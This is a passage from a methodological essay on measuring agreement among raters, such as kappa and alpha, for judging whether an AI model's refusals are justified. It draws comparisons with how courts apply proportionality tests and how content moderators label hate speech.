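Raters will probably say yes to some of the test's questions nearly every time. Most refusals fall under some published policy, for example, so most have a legal basis. Suppose that two raters each say yes to 97% of items. By chance they would both say yes 94.09% of the time and both say no 0.09% of the time, so chance agreement is 94.2%. If they actually agree on 95% of items, then:

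kappa = (0.95 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.14

The score is this low despite 95% agreement because the raters rarely agree on which refusals have no legal basis. Suppose there are 1,000 items. Each rater says no to 30 of them, and they disagree on 50 items in all, so they both say no to only five. When one rater finds that a refusal has no legal basis, the other agrees just one time in six.

Studies often report high agreement with a low kappa. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of annotations but had a kappa of 0.067, because they marked nearly everything as correct. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which only the balance of yeses and noes changes. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, with 52 shared yeses and one shared no, for a kappa of 0.18. Changing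 the shared answers to 27 yeses and 26 noes, with the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

Because of this effect, the set of responses with higher raw agreement can have the lower alpha. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges whether an assistant's responses were refusals. On English requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, where the assistant hardly ever refused, the judges agreed 99.77% of the time, but alpha was 0.40. On requests about violence and similar harms, where refusals were common, they agreed 95.47% of the time and alpha was 0.90.

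Some researchers regard the low values as a fault in kappa and use alternatives. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its test sets are deliberately lopsided, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For the raters who said yes 97% of the time, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is about 0.95. But with two possible answers, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information about the rare cases. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gives raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, which at least lets readers see how much they differ. In some of its samples, kappa was exactly zero because one annotator gave the same answer every time.

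Artstein and Poesio defend the low scores. They argue that reliability requires an ability to tell the categories apart, so when one category is rare, raters must agree on which items belong to it. That seems right if a developer wants to find the refusals that have no legal basis. If the developer only wants a rough estimate of how many refusals have a legal basis, 95% agreement may be good enough. In both cases, a kappa that depends on a few rare answers is unstable, as the single shared "no" in the eye study suggests. To get more of the rare answers, researchers can add refusals that probably fail the question, but the resulting kappa will describe that enriched sample and not the assistant's ordinary traffic.

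### How disagreement accumulates

Suppose a published policy settles the legal basis, which leaves four questions: aim, suitability, necessity and balancing. Suppose also that each rater passes a refusal on each question with probability 0.9, and that all the answers are independent. Two raters then agree on any one question 82% of the time.

The refusal is justified only if it passes all four questions, and the probability that a rater passes it on all four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Both raters find it justified 43% of the time and unjustified 12% of the time, so they agree on the verdict only 55% of the time. When both find it unjustified, they fail it on exactly the same questions less than 20% of the time.

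In this example nothing about the refusal affects the answers, so if every item were like this, kappa would be zero for each question and for the verdict. The percentage falls only because the verdicts are more evenly split than the separate answers. A more realistic assumption is that each question has a right answer, which is debatable for balancing, and that each rater gets it wrong one time in ten. The results then depend on how many questions the refusal really fails:

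| The refusal really | One rater finds it justified | Two raters agree on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| passes all four questions | 66% | 55% |
| fails one question | 7% | 86% |
| fails two questions | 1% | 98% |

Rating mistakes affect good refusals most, because one wrong answer is enough to fail a refusal that should pass. The raters wrongly fail 34% of the refusals that should pass every question, but wrongly pass only 7% of those that should fail one. Training an assistant on such verdicts could make it refuse too little, even if no rater wanted that.

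Now suppose that half the refusals pass every step and the other half fail only on necessity. The raters agree on necessity 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. They agree on the verdict 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37. In Landis and Koch's terms, agreement is "substantial" on necessity but only "fair" on the verdict. Pooling several raters' answers to each question would remove some mistakes before they accumulate, though the verdict implied by the majority answers can differ from the majority verdict.

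These calculations assume that a rater's mistakes on different questions are unrelated. At the other extreme, each rater might form one overall impression of the refusal, favourable with probability 0.9, and answer all four questions accordingly. Two raters would still agree on each question 82% of the time, and their agreement on the verdict would rise from 55% to 82%. But each rater's four answers would carry no more information than a single answer.

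High agreement on the verdict may mean that raters are ignoring the steps. The combinations of answers can help reveal this. If a rater fails 10% of refusals on each of the four questions, independent answers would produce a failure on all four once in 10,000 items, while answers based on a single impression would produce one every ten items. Some refusals are bad in every respect, so a few such cases prove little, but researchers should be suspicious if nearly every refusal passes all four questions or fails all four.

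### What to report

Researchers should report agreement for each question as well as for the verdict, and give both the percentage and a chance-corrected figure, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend. An average over the questions can hide large differences. On the English requests for advice or decisions, their AI judges had an alpha of 0.54 on whether the assistant had explained itself and −0.04, slightly worse than chance, on whether the response was safe. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) found that two AI judges agreed most on the most concrete criterion and hardly at all on the most holistic one, although it had only 26 scores per criterion from each judge. On the proportionality test, raters might therefore agree more about suitability than about balancing.

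The report should also include how often each rater gave each answer. In the study of mental health stigma, agreement fell in the round when a new annotator joined. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. At those rates, the new annotator could not have agreed with either colleague on more than about 63% of items. A rater who fails far more refusals on necessity than the others do may have a different idea of what "equally well" means, which a clearer definition could fix.

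Repeat agreement, how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item later, helps explain why raters differ. If raters agree with one another on 70% of necessity answers but repeat their own answers 95% of the time, they probably hold stable but different views, or read the instructions differently. If both figures are about 70%, carelessness or indecision is a better explanation. Researchers hardly ever measure repeat agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported it (cited in Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026, *Data Annotation as Measurement*).

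No settled rule exists for how long to wait before asking a rater the same question again, and a rater who remembers the first answer may just repeat it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) made this less likely by showing annotators the same pairs of responses after a substantial delay and in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals on a five-point scale. A yes/no question is a stricter test of consistency because any change of answer is a complete reversal. For an AI judge, researchers can simply run the same item again. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), one judge's repeated verdicts agreed about 95% of the time.

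Finally, high overall agreement may mean only that most items were easy, so hard and easy items need separate results. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two AI judges' verdicts on the output of three research systems. Kappa was 0.65 for the clearly weakest system, whose failings both judges could detect, and 0.40 for the best. For refusals, the easy group might include a refusal to help a child with fractions, and the hard group might include the case of the councillor's divorce.

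Researchers should sort the items into easy and hard before they see the raters' answers, or have a separate panel sort them. If "hard" just means that these raters disagreed, low agreement on the hard items is guaranteed. Some easy items can also be questions whose answers the researchers already know, such as whether the local paper had printed the details of the divorce. On those items, researchers can measure the raters' accuracy, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues is a better measure than agreement whenever the correct answer is known.

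## How consistently courts and legal experts apply the test

Two courts rarely decide the same case, so nobody can calculate a kappa to measure agreement between constitutional judges. Courts came closest to judging the same case in 2020 and 2021, when governments in many countries banned or limited religious services to slow the spread of COVID-19, and worshippers sued. *Law, Religion, and the COVID Crisis* (Movsesian, 2021) compared the rulings and found that courts reached different results, but all did so "through intuition and balancing", and that the formal test they were supposed to apply made little apparent difference.

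### Limits on worship during the pandemic

Scotland and England make a useful comparison because judges in both countries apply the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention allows a state to limit religious practice if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as public health, and is necessary in a democratic society.

From January 2021, holding a religious service indoors or outdoors in mainland Scotland was a crime, with a few exceptions such as weddings and funerals. The Reverend William Philip and 26 other church leaders challenged the ban. Lord Braid, who decided the case in March, accepted that the ban served an important aim and would help to achieve it, though he detected a "whiff of irrationality" in closing churches even to people who wanted to pray alone. He then asked whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without "unacceptably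 compromising" its aim. He found that the government had not shown why it was too risky to admit a limited number of people to well-ventilated churches that took precautions, or why guidance would not have been enough.

The ban therefore failed the necessity test, but Lord Braid went on to the balancing step in case he was wrong. He gave little weight to online services, which "might be an alternative to worship" but were not worship. He thought the ban's effect on believers was impossible to measure, but he concluded that the harm to them outweighed the benefit. A defender of balancing could cite this as an example of ranking harms and benefits without a common unit, though a critic could object that nobody can check the ranking.

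In England, Mr Justice Swift had ruled the other way the year before, in *Hussain*. The chairman of a Bradford mosque's committee asked him to suspend the lockdown rules so far as they prevented collective Friday prayers during Ramadan. Swift accepted that the interference was significant, but reasoned that it affected only one aspect of religious observance and would not last. He also thought ministers needed some latitude in deciding which restrictions to lift first. Lord Braid, by contrast, thought it "all too easy" to play down a burden because it was temporary.

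The European Court of Human Rights also sided with the authorities, in *Spînu v. Romania*. During the pandemic, a Romanian prison refused to let a Seventh-day Adventist prisoner out for Sabbath services. It offered him worship by video link, which he declined. Like Lord Braid, the European judges accepted that a video link could not fully replace attending in person. But they counted the offer in the prison's favour, along with the limited duration of the restriction, and unanimously found no violation.

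The facts of these cases differ in ways that make them harder to compare. Swift was ruling on an urgent request early in the pandemic, when less was known about how the virus spread. By the time of the Scottish case, England was letting people attend services with precautions, which presumably made it harder for Scotland to argue that only a ban would work. The Romanian prison had to consider the risk of an outbreak among people who could not leave. A single judge might have reached the same three decisions. But the differences in the facts don't fully explain why Swift and Lord Braid had different views of how much it matters that a burden is temporary and how far to trust the government's judgment.

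American courts do not formally use the proportionality test. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a law that applies to everyone does not usually violate religious freedom just because it makes a religious practice harder, and judges are not supposed to weigh the burden against the benefit. Movsesian argues that judges did so anyway during the pandemic. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), a narrow majority of the Supreme Court let California's limits on religious services stand. Later that year, after Justice Barrett replaced Justice Ginsburg, a narrow majority blocked New York's limits in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*.

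Movsesian's *Restricting Public Worship During Covid* cites a study by Zalman Rothschild of more than 100 federal court cases about these restrictions. No judge appointed by a Democratic president ruled for the worshippers, while 66% of Republican appointees did. Within that Republican group, 82% of Donald Trump's appointees ruled for the worshippers.

If these percentages were the chances that a judge would side with the worshippers in a given case, two Democratic appointees would always agree, two Republican appointees would agree about 55% of the time, and a Democratic and a Republican appointee would agree 34% of the time. These estimates are rough because the judges heard different cases, and some of the variation among Republican appointees must come from differences between the cases.

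Movsesian argues that judges have no completely neutral way to decide whether a government has restricted worship more than it had to, so they rely on what they already believe about the value of religion. If this is right, those beliefs affect judgments of necessity as well as balancing. The American figures fit this explanation well, but those judges had no official list of questions to work through, so the figures cannot show whether such a list would have reduced their disagreement. Movsesian's broader claim that the formal test hardly mattered depends on reading the judges' opinions, and a judge who followed the steps can write much the same opinion as one who used them to justify a hunch. The British cases support the narrower claim that judges who share a test can still give different weight to the same consideration.

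### Which question decides the case

*Proportionality in Action* (2020) covers far more rulings, from the top courts of Germany, Canada, South Africa, Israel, Poland and India. For each court, a constitutional scholar from that country analysed a large sample of proportionality cases, using a coding scheme that made the results comparable. Among other things, the scholars recorded which question a measure failed and whether the court stopped there.

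*Proportionality Analysis by the German Federal Constitutional Court* (Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang, 2020) reports that the vast majority of measures that fail the court's proportionality test fail at balancing. Measures rarely fail on aim, suitability or necessity. When a measure does fail at one of these earlier stages, the court still goes on to balancing half the time, although in theory it could stop.

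Kremnitzer and colleagues find that necessity, which Canadian lawyers call minimal impairment, is central in Canada, where more measures fail at that stage than at any other. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, South Africa's court considers the questions in no set order, and a measure does not have to pass one before the judges consider the next.

Raters could bring the same habits to the case of the councillor's divorce. A rater with German habits might pass the refusal on necessity, because even the discreet satire draws some attention to the divorce, but then fail it on balancing, because the extra privacy is worth so little. A rater with Canadian habits might fail the refusal on necessity, because the discreet satire protects the councillor well enough. Both raters find the refusal unjustified for much the same reason, but they give opposite answers on necessity. A low kappa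 on necessity would then make them seem to disagree about the refusal more than they do.

The outcome depends heavily on how the judge words the necessity question. Lord Braid allowed the milder measure to be somewhat less effective, as long as the loss was acceptable. If he had required it to be equally effective, the Scottish ban would arguably have passed the necessity test, because no milder measure would prevent transmission in churches as well as closing them. Balancing would then have decided the whole case.

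The question can also be too strict if judges read it literally. Moore (2023) explains that Canadian courts ask whether a law impairs the right as little as possible. Hardly any law could meet that standard, presumably because someone can usually think of a slightly milder version. Canadian judges therefore sometimes relax it, and Moore finds that they do so inconsistently from case to case. Even within one country, then, courts may not ask the same question in every case.

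Several of the six courts also blend the questions. Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang (2020), in *Comparative and Empirical Insights into Judicial Practice*, approve of this, arguing that the stages are connected and that judges analyse a case better when they use what they learn at one stage in another. That may well be good advice for a court, which has to reach the right decision and explain it, but it is worse for a team collecting step answers. If a rater's view of the balance has already influenced the answer on necessity, the two answers partly record the same judgment.

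These findings don't show how often the six courts would disagree about the same law, because the courts considered different laws under different constitutions, and the cases that reach them are unusually hard. German measures might seldom fail on necessity because officials look for milder options before they legislate, rather than because judges are lenient. Still, anyone who trains raters on case law should choose the court deliberately, because a rater who learned the test from German judgments would probably use the necessity question differently from one who learned it from Canadian judgments.

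### Experts judging the same attack

Researchers can measure agreement directly by giving many experts the same case. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues did this with the law of war in *Unreliable protection* (2020). Under a 1977 treaty, an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty does not define "excessive". Lawyers also call this rule proportionality, but it involves only balancing. Separate rules require attackers to aim only at military targets and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians (JURIST, *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule*, 2025).

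The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. Statman and colleagues assessed whether the experts' answers converged, whether they responded to the facts that ought to matter, and whether they resisted biases.

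The academics and officers responded to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract, while the laypeople did less well. But neither the academics nor the officers reached a reasonable level of agreement. Part of the disagreement followed nationality. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Americans and non-Americans differed in both groups, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers.

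Experts can respond to the right facts and still disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Suppose one expert would accept up to 5 civilian deaths to destroy a supply depot and up to 10 to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept 50 and 100. Both double their limit for the more valuable target, so they would agree that a given number of deaths is easier to justify for the headquarters. Yet they would give opposite verdicts on any attack on the headquarters expected to kill between 11 and 100 civilians.

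Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the institute that the missing element is a coefficient, a number that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. The researchers had hoped that experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't". Looking for a coefficient again requires a common unit, and experts have to give a precise number for something that may not be precise. The same experts might agree much more often if they only had to say whether a particular attack was lawful. The two experts in the example would both allow an attack on the headquarters expected to kill three civilians and both condemn one expected to kill 500.

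Lawyers do treat some cases as clear. Just Security quotes an example from military manuals in which bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city would be excessive. At the other extreme, most lawyers would accept that an army may bomb a vital munitions factory even if a few civilians will unavoidably die. The disagreement therefore concerns the cases in between, of which there may be a great many. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the study's implications, argues that the experts disagree widely enough to cast serious doubt on whether they can give practical guidance.

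Raters who judge refusals have the easier yes-or-no task, but they too could have different limits, which only borderline items would reveal.

More recent research suggests that such limits reflect lasting values, not just guesswork. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports on six studies by Julia Elad-Strenger, Statman and Thomas Kessler, with thousands of Israeli and American participants. In most of the studies, a country fighting in self-defence was preparing to strike a military headquarters in a populated area. Participants gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. People on the political right consistently gave higher numbers than those on the left, whether the enemy was real or invented, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as outside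 observers.

The gap was mainly associated with how much weight people gave to protecting individuals from harm and treating them fairly. In the last study, changing what participants believed about their own political side's views did not change the participants' own limits. Random error would not line up with politics like this. The participants were laypeople, so the studies cannot explain why the experts in 2020 disagreed, but the political pattern resembles the one among American judges in the worship cases.

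An army can make its officers more consistent by limiting how many civilians a strike may put at risk. JURIST reports that after the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli military allowed mid-level commanders to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers who apply that limit will often agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that 20 is the right number.

Given the experts' disagreement, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would instead focus on the process an army follows before it attacks and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Lord Braid took a similar approach when he reviewed the scientific advice the Scottish government had received. This would be harder to do for AI refusals, because the reasons a model gives may not be what caused the refusal.

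### Why resistance to framing is not agreement

Another experiment reflects better on judges. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2025) presented legal cases to administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects, and varied the framing, meaning how a case was described but not its substance. For example, a government could say that closing churches would save 40 of the 100 people at risk, or that 60 of them would die anyway. The judges' proportionality decisions hardly changed with the framing, which van Aaken and Sarel attribute to legal expertise and professional experience.

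The protection seems to have limits, since the judges remained susceptible to other behavioural effects in decisions unrelated to proportionality. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* also presents evidence that judges decide cases differently when the underlying facts involve gains rather than losses. The proportionality test may protect judges by making them look at both sides of a case, or administrative judges may be used to this kind of decision. If familiarity explains the protection, a list of questions would not protect newly recruited raters in the same way.

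The finding that judges resist framing is compatible with the finding that experts on the law of war disagree with each other. Suppose 200 judges consider a ban on services. Half read that the ban will save 40 people, and the other half read that 60 will die anyway. If 50 judges in each group uphold the ban, the framing has had no overall effect. Yet two judges chosen at random will agree only about half the time, as they would by chance.

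Conversely, judges can agree often even when the framing determines most of their answers. If 95% of the first group uphold the ban and 95% of the second group strike it down, any two judges who read the same description will still agree about 90% of the time. A developer who gave every rater the same wording would see this high agreement but wouldn't know that a different wording would have reversed most of the answers.

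Strong convictions could make judges both resistant to framing and more likely to disagree with each other. A judge who puts great weight on worship will probably strike down the ban under either description, while a colleague who puts great weight on public health will probably uphold it under either. The 2016 experiment on legal experts examined another factor that ought not to affect a verdict, using 331 Israeli lawyers and their own preferences about the policy at issue.

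Individual judges can be inconsistent even when a study finds no overall framing effect. If a change in the description leads ten judges to uphold the ban instead of striking it down, and ten others to do the reverse, the totals stay the same even though 20 decisions have changed. A researcher can identify those judges only by showing the same people both descriptions.

A team of raters can test for framing effects and disagreement in one exercise. The team writes two descriptions of each refusal and gives each rater one of them at random. The difference between the two groups' verdicts gives the average effect of the wording, and the disagreement within each group shows how far raters differ when they read the same words.

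## How much content moderators disagree, and why

Researchers can measure agreement more directly in content moderation than in court rulings, because they routinely ask several people to label the same post. These raters usually judge whether a post is hateful, not whether removing it would be proportionate, but both judgments require them to apply a general standard to a short text and often to guess what the writer meant.

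### How far raters agree

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest project of this kind, in which trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three people read the text of each tweet and called it hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed Twitter's policy at the time, under which a hateful tweet attacks a protected group, such as a religion or nationality. An offensive tweet is abusive or profane but has no such target. Agreement was "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50), but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule. Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish, but each language had only three raters, so the differences may have more to do with the raters than with the languages.

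Two raters then read the tweets that a majority had labelled "hateful" and decided whether each was violent, meaning it threatened people or called for physical harm. Kappa averaged 0.67 across the eight languages, but only 0.49 in separate samples of tweets from four English-speaking countries. The higher figure doesn't prove that violence is easier to recognise than hate, because the raters saw only tweets on which a majority had already agreed.

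Legal training does not obviously produce more agreement. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three people who had studied criminal law, criminology and European law read 100 tweets and decided whether each was prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. They had the text of the three laws and spent about ten hours on the task. Kappa averaged 0.43 for UK law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.19 for Greek law. All three gave the same answer on 67 tweets under UK law and on 52 under Greek law. Crowd workers had already labelled all the tweets as hateful, so the sample had no harmless posts that the experts could easily have agreed on.

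In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) asked ten law students to compare posts with eleven definitions from Canadian law and social media policies. At least three students labelled each post as a violation, not a violation, or unclear. The researchers took the majority answer, to imitate a court's decision. In the first round, this gave 22 violations and 28 unclear posts out of 488. The totals show that even people with legal training often wanted more context before deciding, but they don't show how often individual students disagreed.

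In another study, *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), raters judged Arabic posts that Facebook had removed. They agreed with each other only somewhat more when they applied Facebook's rules (kappa 0.52) than when they gave their own opinion (kappa 0.37).

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions by working moderators to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one decision in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators had taken opposite actions. Moderators here include bots, and nearly half of the disputed decisions came from cases involving a bot. Often a person had restored a comment that a keyword filter had removed. For example, a filter for racist language caught a comment whose writer called themselves a "europoor". When two humans contradicted each other,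 the one who acted second had on average been a moderator for 51 days longer.

### Why they disagree

Some raters are careless. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, recruited 1,228 American adults and excluded 371 (30%) for failing basic checks, such as recognising blatant hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if the rater missed any. Such checks catch raters who are not reading, but they will miss many who get tired.

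But carelessness is probably not the main cause. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which raters highlighted the words that justified their label. Most pairs who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some exactly the same words. They seem to have noticed the same evidence but drawn the line between "hateful" and "offensive" in different places. This is good evidence against carelessness, though it is weaker for short posts with one slur, where there is little else to highlight.

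Raters also lack context. Korre's experts had trouble deciding whether a tweet could incite violence without knowing anything about its readers. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), raters agreed unanimously on whether a sample was toxic only 66% of the time. They never settled one Spanish sample, even after discussion, because they could not tell who or what the speaker was calling a "monstruo". On Reddit, trolling makes up almost 10% of disputed cases and only 5% of undisputed ones, presumably because moderators have to guess whether the writer was sincere. Formatting rules, which don't require that guess, cause few disputes.

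Unclear rules are a separate problem from missing context, though the two are easy to confuse. Korre's experts disagreed about the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two thought the words did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the timing, the political climate and the planned wall on the Mexican border, and found the tweet prosecutable. All three could have looked up the same background, but nobody had told them whether to use it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that researchers often define their categories without explaining how to interpret them. It adds that some tell raters to think about the context in which a tweet might have appeared, which risks making the task more subjective because each rater can imagine a different context.

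Finally, raters bring their own values and experience. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked the 857 people who passed their checks to rate eight social groups, such as immigrants and communists, for warmth and competence, and then to label posts about those groups. People disagreed with the other raters more often about posts that mentioned a group they considered less competent. Each point lower on an eight-point competence scale was associated with about 25% higher odds of disagreement. The posts had already divided experts, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary material. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that labels differed between countries for 692 of its 1,580 posts, and attributed the differences to sarcasm, unfamiliar cultural references and personal bias.

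A single disagreement can have several of these causes. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes an attempt to sort disagreements about toxic comments into errors, answers that were both correct, consequences of an earlier disagreement, and a remainder that the team could not explain in any of these ways. The team often found the sorting difficult because the answers depended on each other. Disagreements about the proportionality test will be hard to sort for the same reason. Two raters may disagree about balancing in the case of the councillor's divorce only because one believes that the local paper has already printed the details.

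### How much depends on who the rater is

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, estimated how much of the disagreement reflects traits such as age, gender and nationality. They used three datasets with an average of 9 to 81 raters per item, and treated each answer as a sum:

answer = how people in general see the text + a shift typical of people with the rater's traits + everything else

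No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in answers to the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed about as often as two from different groups, with a gap of at most 3.1 percentage points.

These numbers make group differences look less important than they are, because a trait that barely helps predict one rater's answer can still decide the majority verdict. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men find a post offensive, and a study has equal numbers of each. Gender then explains only 1% of the variation. Two women agree 50.5% of the time, and a woman and a man agree 49.5% of the time. Yet a large panel of women would usually label the post offensive, and a large panel of men usually would not. For gender to explain 6.2% of the variation, the gap between women and men would have to be about 25 percentage points.

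"Everything else" includes both noise, such as slips of attention, and convictions that a rater has held for decades and that do not follow from age or gender. Measuring whether raters give the same answer when asked again would help to separate the two.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, came to a similar view of demographic traits. Their statistical model includes a separate baseline for each rater, so that a few unusually strict raters do not look like a difference between groups. With this adjustment, no trait had a clear effect by itself in two of their four datasets. Combinations of rater traits and text features mattered more. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

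In a third dataset, how much a rater cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm was the only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves of the sample. The studies of civilian casualties linked a similar value to the gap between left and right. In the fourth dataset, raters who thought a comment should be removed also rated it as more toxic, but those two questions are nearly the same.

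In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) find a clearer role for demographics. When a comment split raters into opposing camps, gender and race consistently explained part of the split. Some comments with only five or six raters stayed polarised however the researchers grouped the raters. They suspect these small panels lacked raters from the group that would explain the split, and estimate that 20 raters per comment are usually enough.

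### What better instructions can change

The best evidence that instructions matter comes from an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Kappa |
|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 0.78 |

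Giving raters only a definition did not improve agreement. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite an earlier study with a similar result, where agreement among raters who saw Twitter's definition had an alpha of just 0.29. Detailed guidelines improved agreement greatly, although the people who received them presumably had values as varied as everyone else's.

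Detailed instructions can therefore remove most of the disagreement that comes from unclear rules, such as whether a rater should consider the border wall. Raters would still need a fuller record of the conversation to know who the "monstruo" was. Instructions also do little to prevent carelessness, and shorter shifts and hidden checks work better for that. Narrower questions may help as well, as a Maltese pilot in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) suggests.

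Differences in values are harder to deal with. Raters can set their own values aside and follow guidelines. If the guidelines say that an official's marriage is private, for example, raters who love satire and raters who hate it can both find that refusing to write about the councillor's divorce protects a legitimate interest. But the people who write the guidelines still have to choose which values to include, so the argument about satire and privacy moves from the raters to them.

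Feedback also raises agreement. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of raters labelled the same posts from Myanmar and discussed the results. Their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. The raters may have learned the standard or learned to predict their partner's labels.

### Comparing moderators with courts

Comparing a kappa of 0.50 for hate speech with the share of cases in which judges dissent, or in which a higher court reverses a lower one, would not show which profession is more consistent, partly because the cases differ so much in difficulty.

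Cases that reach high courts tend to be hard, because people seldom pay to pursue a case with an obvious result and many high courts choose the cases they hear. But most tweets are easy to judge. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that only 0.29% are hateful. How much raters disagree can depend on which posts they are given. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled several sets of posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a set chosen to be safe, but disagreed on 163 posts in a set that Bluesky had moderated.

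Suppose that any two people, whether judges or raters, agree on 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. If 95% of a moderation sample is easy, they will agree on about 96% of it. If only 10% of a court's cases are easy, they will agree on about 64%, even though they are equally consistent in both settings.

Kappa does not correct for the difficulty of the items, and even a sample full of easy items can have a low kappa if one answer is rare. Tonneau's raters agreed on whether a tweet was a scam for more than 97% of tweets, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages.

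A dissent rate depends on the size of the panel. If each judge votes to strike down a law with probability 0.1, independently of the others, any two judges will agree 82% of the time. A panel of three will be divided in 27% of cases and a panel of seven in 52%, even though the judges are no less consistent on the larger panel.

Reversal rates are even less comparable to kappa, because a higher court sees only the cases that somebody appeals, and it knows what the first judge decided. Suppose a second judge, deciding independently, would disagree with 100 of a first judge's 1,000 decisions. The losing parties appeal 60 decisions, including 40 of those 100. Out of deference, the second judge reverses only 20 of those 40. The reversal rate is then 33% of appeals, or 2% of all decisions, although the judges disagree about 10%. With 10% disagreement, kappa would be 0.80 if each judge ruled for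 the government half the time, but 0.44 if each did so 90% of the time.

The Reddit figure has the same weakness as a reversal rate, because a decision counts as undisputed if no second moderator looked at it. Moderators may also leave a decision alone out of loyalty. One moderator interviewed for *Venire* (2024) said the team tries to back up its members' decisions even when it might disagree with them. So the rate at which moderators would disagree if they judged the same cases separately could be well above one in seven. It could also be lower, if colleagues mainly review doubtful cases.

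Judges on a panel also hear the same arguments, discuss the case, follow earlier rulings and usually publish reasons, whereas raters typically read each post alone and pick an answer. Discussion alone can remove a lot of disagreement. The two people who labelled the Bluesky posts initially disagreed on 31 posts in a random set and settled 21 of them by talking. Judges' final votes therefore probably overstate how often they would agree without discussion. But precedent and the duty to give reasons may also create real consistency between cases, since a judge who has to explain departing from an earlier ruling may decide to follow it.

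A fair comparison would give judges and raters the same items, with the same facts, written standard and answer options. It would include both ordinary and difficult items and report results for each separately. Everyone would first answer alone. Researchers would then calculate agreement between pairs, so that panel size did not affect the result. Statman and colleagues did part of this in their study of the law of war, but they used only two scenarios, which is far too few to calculate a kappa.

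In a second round, half of the judges and half of the raters would discuss the items, consult earlier rulings and write down their reasons, while the others would answer again without these steps. If the raters who did this agreed with each other as often as the judges who did, courts' advantage would come mostly from their procedure, which a developer can copy more easily than a judge's training.

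## Splitting the test into separate questions

A developer can easily copy a court's practice of taking the proportionality test one step at a time. Raters answer separate questions about a refusal's aim, suitability, necessity and balancing, in that order, and the developer works out the verdict from their answers. These questions replace the single question of whether the refusal was justified, in the hope that people who disagree about the broad question will agree about the narrower ones.

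### Narrower questions about hateful posts

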